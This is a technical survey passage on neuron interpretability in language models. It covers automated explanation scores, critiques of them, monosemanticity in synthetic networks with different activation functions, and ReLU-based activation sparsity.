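The gap between the two models of equal width is much larger than the uncertainty, which is good evidence that limiting the number of active neurons helps interpretability. Setting the other activations to exactly zero also rules out the problem that Elhage and colleagues suspected in SoLU, because a later normalisation can't recover differences between values that are all zero. But the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to match the ordinary model's loss. The scoring also still gives less weight to weak activations, because active test examples were chosen in proportion to activation strength. Finally, the study used children's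 stories, which contain far fewer unrelated topics for a neuron to respond to than ordinary text does.

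## Automated explanation scores for neurons

GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, has 307,200 neurons, all with GELU activations. A person spending 90 seconds on each would need almost four years of full-time work to rate them all. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe each neuron and then test the descriptions.

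### Explain, simulate, correlate

The procedure has three steps:

1. Explain: the researchers ran 50,000 pieces of text through GPT-2 and picked out those that activated the neuron most. GPT-4 saw some of these texts as lists of tokens with their activations and wrote a short description of the neuron.
2. Simulate: GPT-4 received only the description and some other texts, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token.
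3. Correlate: the explanation score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

For the first two steps, the researchers rescaled each neuron's activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. The largest observed activation became 10, and all negative activations became 0. In one sample prompt, a neuron has a value of 3 on "together", 7 on the "ness" that follows it and 1 on "town", and the description is "phrases related to community". GPT-4's predicted activation is the average of the possible values, weighted by the probability it gives each one. If it gives 8 a probability of 60% and 3 a probability of 40%, the prediction is 6.

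Suppose GPT-4 has described a neuron as responding to words about weather, and the test text has five tokens:

| | Heavy | rain | hit | the | coast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Predicted activation | 4 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both rows have an average of 3. Subtracting it leaves (−1, 5, −3, −3, 2) for the actual activations and (1, 6, −2, −3, −2) for the predicted ones. The correlation is the sum of the products of these differences, divided by the square root of the product of their sums of squares:

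score = (−1 + 30 + 6 + 9 − 4) / √(48 × 54) = 40 / 50.9 ≈ 0.79

The score is below 1 mainly because the description doesn't indicate that the neuron responds to "coast". Halving every prediction wouldn't change the score, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. Perfect predictions would score 1, and predictions based on a description unrelated to the neuron would score about 0.

A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the description captures what the neuron contributes to the model. The researchers therefore also tried replacing the neuron's activations with the predicted ones:

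ablation score = 1 − D(predicted activations) / D(average activation)

D measures how much the model's next-token predictions change, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The denominator is the value of D when the neuron is fixed at its average activation. If D is 0.004 with the predicted activations and 0.010 with the average, the ablation score is 1 − 0.004/0.010 = 0.6.

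Correlation scores tended to rise with ablation scores and took much less compute, so Bills and colleagues used them for most of their results. But descriptions with a correlation of 0.9 had an average ablation score of only about 0.6 on a mixture of top and random texts, and 0.3 on random texts alone. Bills and colleagues also checked that people preferred the higher-scoring descriptions, in case GPT-4's wording carried information that only another copy of GPT-4 could use.

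### Most descriptions scored poorly

OpenAI reports that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8, but most of these neurons were "not very interesting". In *Automated Interpretability*, their course notes on the study, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report that the average score in layer 10 was 0.147 on a mixture of top and random texts.

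Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply in larger models. OpenAI suggests that larger models score lower because their later layers are harder to explain. But GPT-4 may just have described the neurons badly, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that neurons become less interpretable as models grow.

There is good evidence that GPT-4's limitations lowered the scores. People wrote better descriptions than it did, and more capable explainer models got higher average scores. Scores also improved when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples to its description, saw how the neuron responded to them, and revised the description. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is polysemantic.

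The researchers also looked for directions in layer 10 that were easier to describe than its neurons. They started from random directions, then repeatedly wrote a description and adjusted the direction to match the activations that the description predicted. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of neurons. This difference is not surprising, because the search selected directions for their explanation scores, while GPT-2's training never rewarded its neurons for being easy to describe.

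Nearly four months after publication, the team discovered that they had run GPT-2 with an optimised version of GELU instead of the original one. According to their notice, reproduced by the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, the median error in an activation for GPT-2 small was 0.009, and 1% of errors were above 0.084. Errors of this size hardly matter for a neuron's strongest activations, which determine most of its description. But they are large compared with GELU's negative values, which never go below about −0.17. Anyone studying those values should recompute the activations first.

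### OpenAI's activation-function experiment

One experiment in the study directly tested the effect of the activation function. OpenAI summarizes it in one sentence: "Training models with different activation functions improved explanation scores." The summary doesn't name the functions or give figures for the improvement or the effect on training loss. The paper's credits mention a "sparse activation function", so the researchers presumably designed at least one of the functions to leave few neurons active.

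The claim is encouraging because it suggests that the activation function can affect an automated measure as well as human ratings. It doesn't show whether ReLU, GELU or SwiGLU does best.

The missing loss figures matter because smaller models got higher explanation scores in the same study. If a new activation function made a model less capable, its neurons might score higher for the same reason that a smaller model's do. Ruling this out would require comparing models with the same loss.

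Explanation scores can also differ between ReLU and GELU neurons for reasons largely unrelated to what the neurons represent. The predicted activations are never negative, and the explainer receives every negative activation as 0. A GELU neuron's small negative values still vary from token to token, so they lower the correlation even if the description of its positive activations is perfect.

Take a GELU neuron that activates on one token in 1,000. Suppose its activation there is 1 higher than its average on other tokens, where its values vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. A description that identifies the right tokens perfectly would score

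√[ 0.001 × 0.999 × 1² / (0.001 × 0.999 × 1² + 0.999 × 0.05²) ] ≈ 0.53

on ordinary text. The same neuron with ReLU would have exact zeros on all the other tokens and score 1. If the GELU neuron's activation were 5 higher instead of 1, it would score 0.95, so the problem mainly affects weak or very rare activations. Adding top-activating texts to the test also reduces it, because the neuron is then active on more of the tokens. Even so, a modest advantage for ReLU in explanation scores could come from the definition of the function.

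### How accurate are the best descriptions?

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 neuron descriptions chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8. It treated each description as a claim that the neuron activates on all text that fits the description and on no other text.

To see whether the neuron activated on everything its description covers, researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each in a sentence. To see what else it activated on, they searched a large collection of text for its activations and had GPT-3.5 decide which ones fit the description. They checked these test sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid.

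On average, a neuron activated on 64% of the examples that fit its description, and only 50% of the text that activated it matched the description. One neuron that GPT-4 had described as responding to four-digit years activated on "1959" in a sentence about Castro but not on "2003" in another. Another neuron, supposedly for days of the week, did not activate on "Thursday".

These error rates are compatible with the high scores. Huang and colleagues say that the score used only ten texts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. They give the hypothetical example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but this can lower the score only if "2001" appears in one of the random texts. If "2001" occurs in one text in 1,000, the chance of that is about 0.5%. When it doesn't appear, the description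 can score a perfect 1.

The explanation score gives little weight to mistakes about rare words, while the precision test gives every example on GPT-3.5's list equal weight. The score is therefore a reasonable way to check whether a description summarises the neuron's strongest activations, but the precision test's error rates are more relevant if you want to rely on the description for rare text.

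The test counts a neuron as active if its activation is above zero. For GPT-2's GELU neurons, this treats an activation of 0.01 like one of 5, so many of the apparent errors could be activations too small to matter. A higher threshold would exclude these, but it might also count neurons as inactive on more of the examples that fit their descriptions.

Among these 300 descriptions, those with higher explanation scores were not more accurate (correlation −0.1). However, all 300 scored between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range. A sample with the full range of scores would be a fairer test.

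Huang and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to find a concept using groups of neurons with similar descriptions. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high. F1 was 0.73 for 16 neurons with similar descriptions and 0.69 for 16 random neurons, so with that many neurons, a classifier can find the concept almost as well without any descriptions.

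In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether the model uses the neurons as their descriptions suggest. Suppose GPT-2 correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" and a neuron supposedly represents years. If the description is right, replacing the neuron's activation with the one it has when the prompt says 1959 should make the model answer 1960. They found no evidence that the model uses the neurons this way.

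This is a strong objection to using the descriptions to control a model, but a weaker one to the descriptions themselves, because Bills and colleagues described only the text that activates a neuron. A neuron might reliably detect years while other neurons supply the year for this task.

### Neurons against learned features

The same procedure can score any direction in a model's activations, including the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* applied OpenAI's method to learned features, random directions and the neuron basis, with 40 to 150 features of each kind. The learned features had the highest scores. SAE features also did far better than neurons in the human ratings from Anthropic's one-layer model.

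These samples are small. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between the averages of two groups of 40 would have a standard error of about 0.045, so a gap of less than 0.09 could easily be due to chance. The comparison also applied a ReLU to only some kinds of feature. The resulting zeros could raise those features' scores, just as they raise a ReLU neuron's score relative to a GELU neuron's.

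A more basic objection is that a good explanation score doesn't show that the transformer has learned anything. Researchers found that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights get explanation scores similar to those of SAEs trained on ordinary transformers. A random transformer still carries information about which token it received, so an SAE can find a feature that activates on "rain". GPT-4 could describe that feature perfectly, even though the transformer has had no training.

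A high score therefore shows that a neuron's activation pattern is easy to describe, but not that training produced the pattern. Comparisons of activation functions could use untrained models as a control. If untrained ReLU neurons scored higher than untrained GELU neurons, part of any gap between trained models would come from the shape of the function.

### Two descriptions for every Llama neuron

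*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the non-profit lab Transluce, extended the method to a SwiGLU model, describing all 458,752 neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Arora and colleagues later traced neuron circuits in the same model.

Since a gated neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, researchers collected the top examples for each sign separately and described each set. The two sets are sometimes related. For example, one neuron activates most negatively on places in the Pacific Northwest, such as Portland and Puget Sound, and most positively on phrases such as "east coast" and "Eastern Sierra". A single list of the largest positive activations would have missed the Pacific Northwest examples.

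Two descriptions still don't cover the four sign combinations of the gate value and linear value. Activations with a negative gate value are usually smaller, so both values may be positive in all the top positive examples. For OLMo's "again" neuron, both values were negative in the clearest examples, which this method could miss. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviours depend on activations below the range they described.

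This method changes OpenAI's procedure in several ways. The explainer sees text with the strongly activating tokens marked, instead of a list of numbers, and writes many possible descriptions. A simulator uses each description to predict the neuron's activations on held-out text, which consists of the 20 most strongly activating examples and five random ones. The method keeps the description that gives the best predictions. The simulator is a copy of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned for this task.

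Trying several descriptions makes a large difference. For the positive activations of one neuron in the last layer, five attempts had these scores:

| Description (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| Official documentation or technical terms | 0.01 |
| Technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" | 0.86 |

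Without the description that scored 0.86, the best score would have been 0.28, and this neuron would have seemed hard to explain.

For the final dataset, the researchers generated 25 descriptions per set and kept the best. On the neurons that they also described by hand, the automated descriptions scored an average of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the human ones. The comparison probably favours the automated descriptions. The simulator was trained to predict activations from machine-written descriptions, so it may work better with their style. The automated descriptions were also the best of 25 attempts, an advantage the human ones may not have had.

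### What a better description may hide

Some neurons score low because no short phrase could describe them. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeuronScope* that neurons that respond to several concepts are hard to describe in one pass. Their system uses several language-model agents to describe such neurons.

A description that lists several concepts could give a more accurate account of a polysemantic neuron, but it would also change what the score measures. The description "French text, car parts and the word 'again'" might predict all of a neuron's activations and score close to 1, even though the neuron is polysemantic. To compare activation functions by their explanation scores, researchers would have to limit the number of concepts in a description or penalise longer lists.

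Even a perfect description of what activates a neuron leaves out the neuron's effect. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might cause the model to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences.

Output-based descriptions start from the tokens that a neuron makes more or less likely. If the text that most strongly activates a neuron mentions companies winning bidding contests, a description based on that text might be "business competition". If the neuron also promotes "war" in several languages, that suggests a broader concept of conflict. Researchers have used output-based descriptions to find text that activates features that had seemed dead. These descriptions can be less useful for neurons in early layers, whose main effect may be on later layers. For a SwiGLU neuron, the description must also state the sign of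 the activation.

### Why scores from different studies can't be ranked

It would be tempting to compare the average of 0.61 for Llama's SwiGLU neurons with the 0.147 for GPT-2 XL's layer 10 and conclude that SwiGLU neurons are about four times as easy to explain. But almost everything else about the two procedures differs too. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which scored features from 154 SAEs, used yet another procedure:

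| | Bills and colleagues | Choi and colleagues | *Jumping Ahead* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons, one sign at a time | SAE features |
| Explainer | GPT-4 | GPT-4o-mini with additional training, best of 25 attempts | Gemini Flash |
| Simulator | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 8B with additional training | Gemini Flash |
| Test text | Other top and random texts | 20 top texts and 5 random ones, held out | The texts used to write the description |

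Scoring a description on the texts used to write it makes the test easier, because the explainer can mention details that occur only in those texts. The mixture of test texts can also change the score, even if the neuron and the description stay the same. Suppose a neuron's activations average 5 with a standard deviation of 2 when it is active, and are zero otherwise. A description that predicts only whether the neuron is active would score 0.92 if the neuron were active on 10% of the test tokens, but 0.62 if it were active on 90%.

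Other methods use different scales. Atkinson and Feucht discuss SASC, in which a language model writes new text to fit a description of the neuron. The score is how much more strongly the neuron responds to this text than to unrelated text, measured in standard deviations, so it cannot be converted into a correlation. Its developers tested SASC on artificial detectors whose correct descriptions they knew, and it recovered 88% of those descriptions. Explanations of real neurons can't be checked this way because their correct descriptions aren't known.

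Cost is no longer a good reason to rely on scores from different studies. Describing all of Llama's neurons would cost about $21,000 at Choi and colleagues' estimate of $0.046 per neuron. EleutherAI estimates that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features with Llama 3.1 costs $1,300, compared with around $200,000 for earlier methods. Training matched models with different activation functions would probably cost far more than explaining their neurons.

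## ReLU, GELU, ReGLU and SwiGLU trained on the same synthetic data

Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, trained small networks with ReLU, GELU, ReGLU and SwiGLU on the same synthetic data and measured how closely each neuron corresponded to one part of it. With synthetic data, researchers decide what there is to learn, whereas a language model's neurons have no known correct descriptions to check a score against.

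The study used networks with a single layer of 4,096 neurons, not language models. Each network takes 40 or 60 numbers as input and predicts one number. The researchers mainly wanted to explain why such networks can learn from relatively little data, and comparing activation functions was a smaller part of the paper.

### The data

Every input belongs to one of several equally common clusters, and each cluster has its own rule for the output. Suppose there are two clusters and four input numbers. The first two numbers are close to (1, 0) in cluster A and close to (0, 1) in cluster B. The output depends only on the third number in cluster A and only on the fourth in cluster B. Given the input (1.1, −0.1, 0.7, 2.0), the network should apply A's rule to 0.7 and ignore 2.0. The training data doesn't include cluster labels, so the network has to learn the clusters from the inputs and outputs.

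In general, the output for an input x from cluster c is

y = g(v · x) + noise

where v is the cluster's predictive direction and g is its curve, which is quadratic, cubic, a sine or a hyperbolic tangent. The researchers used three versions of the task, each with 500,000 training examples:

| Version | Clusters | Input numbers | Predictive directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate coordinates | 25 | 60, of which 10 are irrelevant | One input number per cluster |
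| One direction | 50 | 40 | One random direction per cluster |
| Three directions | 50 | 40 | Three random directions per cluster |

### What was the same for all four functions

All four networks had the same training data, the same width and the same tiny scale of starting weights. The researchers tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each activation function. In the two versions with 50 clusters, they tried 18 combinations on half the training data, kept the one with the lowest validation error, and trained three networks per function with different random seeds. With three directions, the best learning rate for both ReLU and GELU was the highest one tried, so a higher one might have suited them better.

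The networks had the same width, but the gated ones had about twice as many parameters because each gated neuron has a second set of input weights. The networks also ended up with very different errors.

### Specialization and monosemanticity

The researchers analyzed only "active" neurons, a label based on the size of a neuron's weights rather than how often it fires. They multiplied the length of each neuron's input weights by the size of its output weight, ranked the neurons by the result, and kept the smallest group that accounted for 99.9% of the total.

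They then measured how much of a neuron's input weight vector w lies along the centre μ and predictive direction v of a single cluster. Both have length 1 and are at right angles, so the specialization score is

S = √[ (w · μ)² + (w · v)² ] / length of w

A neuron counts as specialized if S is at least 0.9 for some cluster. For example, if w has length 1, with components of 0.6 along the centre and 0.7 along the predictive direction, S is √0.85, or about 0.92. With three predictive directions, the formula includes all three. The test is stricter for gated neurons because both input vectors have to reach 0.9 for the same cluster.

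A specialized neuron can still respond to every cluster. If all its weight lies along one cluster's predictive direction, S is 1, but inputs from the other clusters vary just as much along that direction and activate the neuron just as strongly. Abedsoltan and colleagues therefore also calculated a monosemanticity score, M. A neuron's activation energy in a cluster is its mean squared activation on inputs from that cluster, and

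M = energy in the neuron's own cluster / sum of its energies in all clusters

Take a neuron that specializes in cluster A, in a task with three clusters:

| | Cluster A | Cluster B | Cluster C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 4 on half the inputs, 0 on the rest | 1 on every input | 1 on every input |
| Average activation | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Activation energy | 8 | 1 | 1 |

M is 8/10, or 0.8, although cluster A accounts for only half of the neuron's average activation. Squaring emphasizes strong activations, so a weak second meaning hardly lowers the score. A neuron that responded equally to all three clusters would score 0.33, and one with equal responses to 50 would score 0.02.

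Squaring also removes the sign, which suits gated neurons because their sign is arbitrary. But a SwiGLU neuron with an activation of 3 throughout cluster A and −3 throughout cluster B would score only 0.5, even though each sign corresponds to a single cluster.

### The scores

These are the results for the version with one direction per cluster, with standard deviations over the three runs:

| | ReLU | GELU | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
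|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active neurons | 3,332 ± 69 | 502 ± 5 | 399 ± 8 | 692 ± 15 |
| Specialized (% of active) | 22.2 ± 0.6 | 74.6 ± 1.4 | 75.3 ± 1.8 | 39.9 ± 1.4 |
| Average M of specialized neurons | 0.969 ± 0.001 | 0.660 ± 0.009 | 0.985 ± 0.001 | 0.655 ± 0.024 |
| M above ½ (% of specialized) | 99.5 ± 0.1 | 65.4 ± 1.6 | 99.2 ± 0.2 | 68.9 ± 3.2 |
| Test error | 0.0305 ± 0.0004 | 0.0268 ± 0.0003 | 0.0107 ± 0.0004 | 0.0041 ± 0.0004 |

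The gap in M between the two ReLU-based functions (ReLU and ReGLU) and the two smooth ones (GELU and SwiGLU) is far larger than the variation between runs. ReGLU's small lead over ReLU is also larger than that variation, but the difference between GELU and SwiGLU isn't. GELU and ReGLU are tied on the share of specialized neurons. The differences in test error are all well above the variation between runs, and SwiGLU's error is less than a seventh of ReLU's.

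With three directions per cluster, average M was 0.981 for ReLU, 0.718 for GELU, 0.996 for ReGLU and 0.588 for SwiGLU. This time GELU scored clearly higher than SwiGLU. But in the version with separate coordinates, ReLU's average was much lower and about the same as SwiGLU's, so using ReLU doesn't guarantee a high score.

The standard deviations reflect only variation from the starting weights and the order of training examples. All three runs used the same clusters and data, so we don't know how much the scores would vary with other clusters.

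### Most ReLU neurons have no score

The monosemanticity score covers only specialized neurons, which leaves out more than three quarters of the active ReLU neurons. Multiplying the share of active neurons that specialized by the share of those with M above one half gives a very different ranking:

| Specialized and M above ½ (% of active) | ReLU | GELU | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | 22 | 49 | 75 | 27 |
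| Three directions | 24 | 56 | 95 | 36 |

The ReLU networks had the smallest share of active neurons that passed both tests. But they also had the most neurons that passed, about 740 with one direction compared with about 300 for ReGLU, because many more of their neurons were active. Some of the unscored neurons might also respond mainly to one cluster, even if their weights don't meet the specialization threshold.

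ReLU had the lowest share of specialized neurons of the four functions in all three versions, whether the threshold was 0.7 or 0.9. Weight decay alone doesn't explain the large number of active ReLU neurons. In the version with separate coordinates, all four functions used the same learning rate and weight decay, and the ReLU networks still had about 3,900 active neurons while the others had between 250 and 430.

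The choice of task seems to matter, though. An earlier version of the paper used 10 clusters and 2,048 neurons, and measured alignment with the predictive direction alone. The ReLU network had 613 active neurons and the GELU network had 1,710, the opposite of the later pattern. At the stricter threshold, 33% of the active ReLU neurons counted as specialized, compared with 28% for GELU.

Deleting all but the active neurons, to test whether those were enough for the task, made almost no difference to the gated networks. With separate coordinates, the deletion raised the ReLU network's error from 0.054 to 0.085, but retraining only the output weights brought it back to 0.054. In the GELU network with one direction per cluster, retraining removed most of the added error but not all of it, so some of what that network had learned must have been in neurons that the analysis left out.

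### Exact zeros can raise the score

ReLU's exact zeros can give it an advantage here, as they can with explanation scores. Suppose a neuron's activation energy is 1 in its own cluster and its pre-activation is −1.5 on every input from the other 49. With ReLU, M is 1. With GELU, each of those inputs gives an activation of about −0.1, which is an energy of 0.01 per cluster, so

M = 1 / (1 + 49 × 0.01) ≈ 0.67

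This is close to GELU's actual average of 0.66, but the match doesn't show that negative values caused the low score. GELU neurons might also have strong positive activations on other clusters, which would be a more serious kind of polysemanticity. Recalculating the scores with negative activations set to zero would show how much each contributes. In a SwiGLU neuron, the linear value multiplies the small negative output of SiLU, so its effect on the score can be larger.

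Language models use some of these small values for grammar, so they aren't just an artefact. But M can give equal scores to a neuron with the same faint activation on 49 clusters and a neuron that responds strongly to two, even though the first is easier to describe.

### Why the neurons specialize

Abedsoltan and colleagues proved that neurons specialize, but only for ReLU and in a simplified setting. They assumed that every cluster has the same cubic curve, that the centres and predictive directions are all at right angles to one another, and that the network starts with tiny input weights and output weights of zero.

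The network's output is close to zero early in training, so the neurons hardly affect one another. Each one turns its weights in the direction that best matches the target output. Let m be the neuron's alignment with a cluster's centre and p its alignment with that cluster's predictive direction. Ignoring signs, the cluster's contribution to the match is proportional to

m × n(m) × p³

where n is the density of a standard normal distribution. Over all the clusters, the squares of m and p have to add up to 1, so a neuron that aligns more with one cluster must align less with the others.

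Because of the cube, dividing the weights between clusters weakens the match. For one cluster, the best choice is m ≈ 0.46 and p ≈ 0.89, which gives about 0.116. Dividing the weights equally between two clusters gives at most about 0.061, roughly half as much. The equal split is also unstable, because shifting the weights slightly towards one cluster improves the match, and training then increases the imbalance.

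A neuron's random starting weights determine which cluster it ends up with, and all clusters are equally likely. For 50 clusters, the proof shows that about 430 neurons are enough to cover every cluster with at least 99% probability. The networks in the experiments had nearly ten times as many neurons.

According to the proof, every neuron aligns with one cluster early in training if the starting weights are small enough. In the trained ReLU networks, only 16% to 24% of active neurons met the 0.9 threshold, so the proof explains at most part of what happened in them. The researchers point out that it concerns alignment, not monosemanticity. It also can't explain the differences between ReLU and the other three functions.

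### Does the result carry over to language models?

Calculating M requires knowing which cluster each input belongs to. For text, somebody would have to choose the clusters, and the choice would affect the score. A neuron that responds equally to French news and French recipes scores 1 if French is a single cluster and 0.5 if news and recipes are separate clusters. Each synthetic input also belongs to exactly one cluster, while a token in text can be French, a plural noun and part of a recipe.

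The networks also had at least 80 neurons for every cluster, so they had little need for superposition. An activation function that gives clean neurons under these conditions might not do so in a language model, where features probably have to share neurons.

The starting values could matter as well. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found that the share of monosemantic neurons in small GELU networks peaked sharply when the offsets started at about −1. Abedsoltan and colleagues started all offsets at zero and didn't tune this setting. They also used tiny starting weights, which make GELU and SiLU almost linear at first, while ReLU has its bend at any scale, so identical starting weights don't put the four functions in an equivalent position.

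*Sparsity Moves Computation* (Smithline and Mascioli, 2026) seems to contradict ReGLU's good result. The study trained one-layer transformers on arithmetic and counting tasks, using gated and ungated feed-forward layers with equal parameter counts. One task was addition modulo 113, which transformers can learn to solve by representing numbers as waves of different frequencies. In ungated layers, individual neurons tend to respond to particular frequencies. In gated layers, each neuron's response was less concentrated on one frequency, but the same structure was still present in combinations of neurons. Looking at neurons one by one would therefore reveal less of what a gated layer had learned.

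The two studies may be compatible, because Smithline and Mascioli used only SiLU and GELU in their gates. In the synthetic clusters too, adding a gate seemed to help only with ReLU:

| Specialized (% of active) | ReLU | ReGLU | GELU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate coordinates | 16 | 44 | 78 | 58 |
| One direction | 22 | 75 | 75 | 40 |
| Three directions | 24 | 95 | 71 | 63 |

The effect of a gate might therefore depend on the activation function inside it. Part of the drop from GELU to SwiGLU could come from the stricter test for gated neurons, or from the change from GELU to SiLU. Adding GEGLU and ungated SiLU networks would separate the effect of the gate from that of the activation function.

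## Putting ReLU back into language models for activation sparsity

Engineers have a practical reason to prefer ReLU because a model can skip calculations for any neuron whose activation is exactly zero. In *ReLU Strikes Back*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple argue for a return to ReLU for this reason. They trained the same model from scratch with several activation functions, and also changed the activation function in models that were already trained. They wanted to reduce the computation needed to generate text, not to make neurons interpretable, but their comparisons are better controlled than those in most neuron research.

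### Why zeros save computation

If a neuron's activation is zero, the computer can skip loading the neuron's output vector from memory and multiplying it by the activation. Skipping the load saves more time, because a model that generates one token at a time spends nearly all its time (99.3%, by an estimate Mirzadeh and colleagues cite) moving weights from memory to the processor.

The model still needs a neuron's input weights to compute whether its activation is zero. In an ungated model such as OPT 6.7B, zeros therefore save computation only in the output matrix, which accounts for about a third of the total. With 97% zeros, computation falls from 6.6 billion to 4.5 billion operations per token, a 32% reduction. Zeros can save more in a gated model. If ReLU sets a neuron's gate term to zero, the linear value no longer matters, so the model can skip that neuron's weights in two of the three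 matrices.

These savings are harder to turn into speed on GPUs, whose hardware and software work best on large, regular blocks of numbers. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, point out that standard sparse software often runs slower than doing every multiplication. With software written for the purpose, their sparse 2-billion-parameter model processed text 20.5% faster than its non-sparse counterpart.

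### Four activation functions, one training recipe

Mirzadeh and colleagues chose four functions from the Swish family, x σ(βx), in which a larger β gives a sharper bend at zero. The four were SiLU, GELU, ReLU and the function with β = 8, which lies between GELU and ReLU.

| β | Function | Output for an input of −1 | Lowest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SiLU | −0.27 | −0.28 |
| 1.7 | Approximately GELU | −0.15 | −0.16 |
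| 8 | No common name | −0.0003 | −0.035 |
| No limit | ReLU | 0 | 0 |

They trained OPT 1.3B from scratch with each of the four functions on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, keeping the architecture, data and training recipe the same. The four models had very similar accuracy on standard tests, although GELU and SiLU were sometimes slightly ahead. The researchers say slightly longer training would close this gap. Sparsity increased with β and was highest for ReLU.

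Measuring sparsity by counting exact zeros favours ReLU, which sets every negative input to zero. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines sparsity as the largest share of activations that one can remove without a meaningful loss of quality. This definition works for any activation function, so a SiLU model can be sparse too.

The activation function also affected the neurons' pre-activations, the values they compute before applying it. All four models started with the same distribution, but the distributions gradually diverged. The closer the function was to ReLU, the more the model's pre-activations clustered around zero.

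Some of the clustering around zero might reflect a difference in scale rather than in what the neurons learned to detect. If you halve a ReLU neuron's input weights and offset and double its output vector, it adds exactly the same thing to the residual stream, but its pre-activations are half as large. The same rescaling would change what a GELU or SiLU neuron adds, because the shape of its curve depends on the size of the input.

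### Converting finished models

Training a large model again just to change its activation function would be very expensive. Mirzadeh and colleagues instead replaced the function in existing models and trained them a little further, a process they call relufication. It has two stages:

1. Replace the activation function in the feed-forward layers with ReLU, then train on 30 billion tokens. In Falcon 7B, ReLU replaces GELU. In Llama 7B, it replaces the SiLU inside SwiGLU.
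2. Insert another ReLU after each normalisation layer, with 50 billion tokens of training. This puts zeros into the vectors that enter the attention and feed-forward layers, so the model can also skip parts of the matrices that read those vectors.

After the first stage, Llama has ReGLU neurons. Each is active only when its gate value is positive, and its activation then takes the sign of the linear value, which can be positive or negative. Relufication therefore reduces the four sign combinations of a SwiGLU neuron to two, which still leaves more to interpret than in an ordinary ReLU neuron.

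The second stage applies ReLU to the individual coordinates of a normalised copy of the residual stream, leaving the neurons' activation function unchanged. This could turn those coordinates into a privileged basis, but the study didn't examine whether they acquired any meaning.

The table gives the share of zeros among neuron activations, the average accuracy on nine tests and the computation per token.

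| Model | Zeros | Average accuracy | Billion operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B, original | 1% | 66.8% | 6.6 |
| Falcon 7B, stage 1 | 94% | 65.2% | 4.1 |
| Falcon 7B, stage 2 | 95% | 64.8% | 2.2 |
| Llama 7B, original | 0% | 68.4% | 6.6 |
| Llama 7B, stage 1 | 62% | 67.1% | 4.8 |
| Llama 7B, stage 2 | 65% | 66.4% | 2.9 |

In the first stage, accuracy fell by 1.6 points for Falcon and 1.3 for Llama. The Llama figure is slightly uncertain because the nine scores printed for the original model average 69.9%, not the reported 68.4%. The discrepancy probably comes from the original model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, which is about 15 points higher than after conversion. No other score differs by more than three points. If the HellaSwag score is a misprint, the 68.4% average may well be right; otherwise, the loss is 2.8 points.

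The results also varied between tasks, which the averages don't show. Falcon lost 5.3 points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, but no points on trivia questions.

Some of the loss may come from the additional training rather than ReLU, since the new data differed from the original data. To check this, the researchers also trained versions with GELU and SiLU and compared them on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The Llama versions scored 35.1% with SiLU, 35.9% with GELU and about 35% with ReLU, so ReLU seems to have done little or no harm on this exam. The three Falcon versions scored between 26% and 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the exam was too hard for Falcon to be a useful comparison.

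Llama ended up with far fewer zeros than Falcon because more of its gate values were above zero before the conversion, which hardly changed their distribution. The researchers then tried a shifted function, ReLU(x − 1), which outputs zero for any gate value below 1. About 95% of Llama's gate values fall below 1, yet after further training the model was about as accurate as with ordinary ReLU. The share of zeros therefore depends heavily on the cut-off, and the difference between Falcon's 94% and Llama's 62% doesn't show that Falcon's neurons are more selective.

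### What does ReLU cost in 2026?

Later work extended relufication to newer models. *ProSparse* (2024) converted Llama 2 7B and 13B and a smaller model, MiniCPM-1B, with the aim of getting as many zeros as possible. *Turbo Sparse* (2024) introduced dReLU, which applies ReLU to both values of a gated neuron:

activation = ReLU(gate value) × ReLU(linear value)

According to *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), further training recovered most of the original models' performance. A dReLU neuron would be simpler to describe than a SwiGLU neuron. It is active only when its gate and up-projection values are both positive, and its activation is never negative, so it always pushes the residual stream in the same direction.

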